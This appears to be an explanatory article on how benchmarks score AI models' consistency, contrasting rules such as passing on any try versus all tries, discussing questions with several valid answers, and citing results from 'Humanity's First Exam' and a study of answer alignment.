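The strictest measure, family pass⁴, applies the second rule to a whole group. The model has to get all 16 answers right (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and solved every group at least once, but on average they passed only 85.8% of groups on this measure.

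If errors occurred at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass 61% of the groups (0.97¹⁶). The leading models pass far more, so their errors must be concentrated in a few groups that they often get wrong.

Applied to questions with several valid answers and one on file, the same measures would be badly misleading. The model in the opening example, which is always right, matches the file on a third of its tries. Here are its scores on a single question under different rules:

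| Rule | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| At least one of four tries matches the answer on file | 80% |
| All four tries match the answer on file | 1.2% |
| All four tries give the same valid answer, whichever it is | 3.7% |
| All four tries are in the valid set | 100% |

This model never makes a mistake, yet the gap between the first two rows is 79 points, nearly as wide as the 80.1-point gap over groups for the least reliable of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*.

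*Humanity's First Exam* largely avoids the problem through its choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues limited it to text answers that a grader can judge objectively, and each original question tests a single ability. One question asks for the colours of certain letters in a neon sign, in order, and another asks how many mugs in the forefront of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each has one expected answer, although the mug count depends on which mugs are considered to be in the forefront.

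A check with human raters also helps screen out questions that have valid answers missing from the answer key. According to Faisal, at least three of four people answered each original question correctly. If people split evenly among three valid answers and the key listed only one, a question would pass this check only 11% of the time.

Some of the exam's questions may still have more than one correct answer. A group of 52 tests whether models obey strict rules about what to avoid or how to format a reply. A request of this type, such as writing a sentence without the letter "e", has countless right answers, so the grader should check whether the reply follows the rule instead of comparing it with a reference.

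Obaid ul Islam and colleagues define consistency by correctness, so two answers don't have to match. They asked 16 models the same question alone and as part of a longer request, and counted the two answers as aligned if both were right or both were wrong. By this definition, "printer" in one reply and "diplomat" in the other would be aligned, as long as the grader listed both as correct.

The definition's drawback is that it also counts two different wrong answers as aligned. For example, the First Punic War lasted from 264 to 241 BCE, but a model might answer "264 to 243 BCE" to the short question about its dates and "264 to 241 AD" to the long one. Alignment was 73% to 78% for nearly every model, but every model gave more pairs of wrong answers than pairs of right ones. The researchers therefore added a signed score, which gives +1 to a pair of right answers, −1 to a pair of wrong ones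 and 0 to a mixed pair. The models' scores ranged from −0.01 to −0.51.

It is fair to require a correct answer every time, for any question, if the grader accepts every valid answer. Requiring the same answer every time is fair when the question has only one valid answer, such as Walt Disney's date of birth. It can also be fair when a task needs a stable choice, as when a library catalogue has room for one occupation per author. The prompt should then state how to choose, for example by taking the occupation that a named encyclopedia lists first.

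Related versions of a question must also have the same set of valid answers. Changing "When was Walt Disney born?" to "What is Walt Disney's year of birth?" keeps the set the same if the grader accepts the year alone for both. Shortening the name to "Disney" adds a possible answer, 1893, the year Roy Disney was born. A model that changes its answer after such an edit may be answering a different question.

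The stricter demand is often fair again when the question asks for a complete answer. A model that has learned the names of Elizabeth II's four children should list all four every time, and a good reply about *Got Talent* should give both panels every time. The grader should ignore order, so that "Anne, Charles, Edward, Andrew" matches "Charles, Anne, Andrew, Edward".
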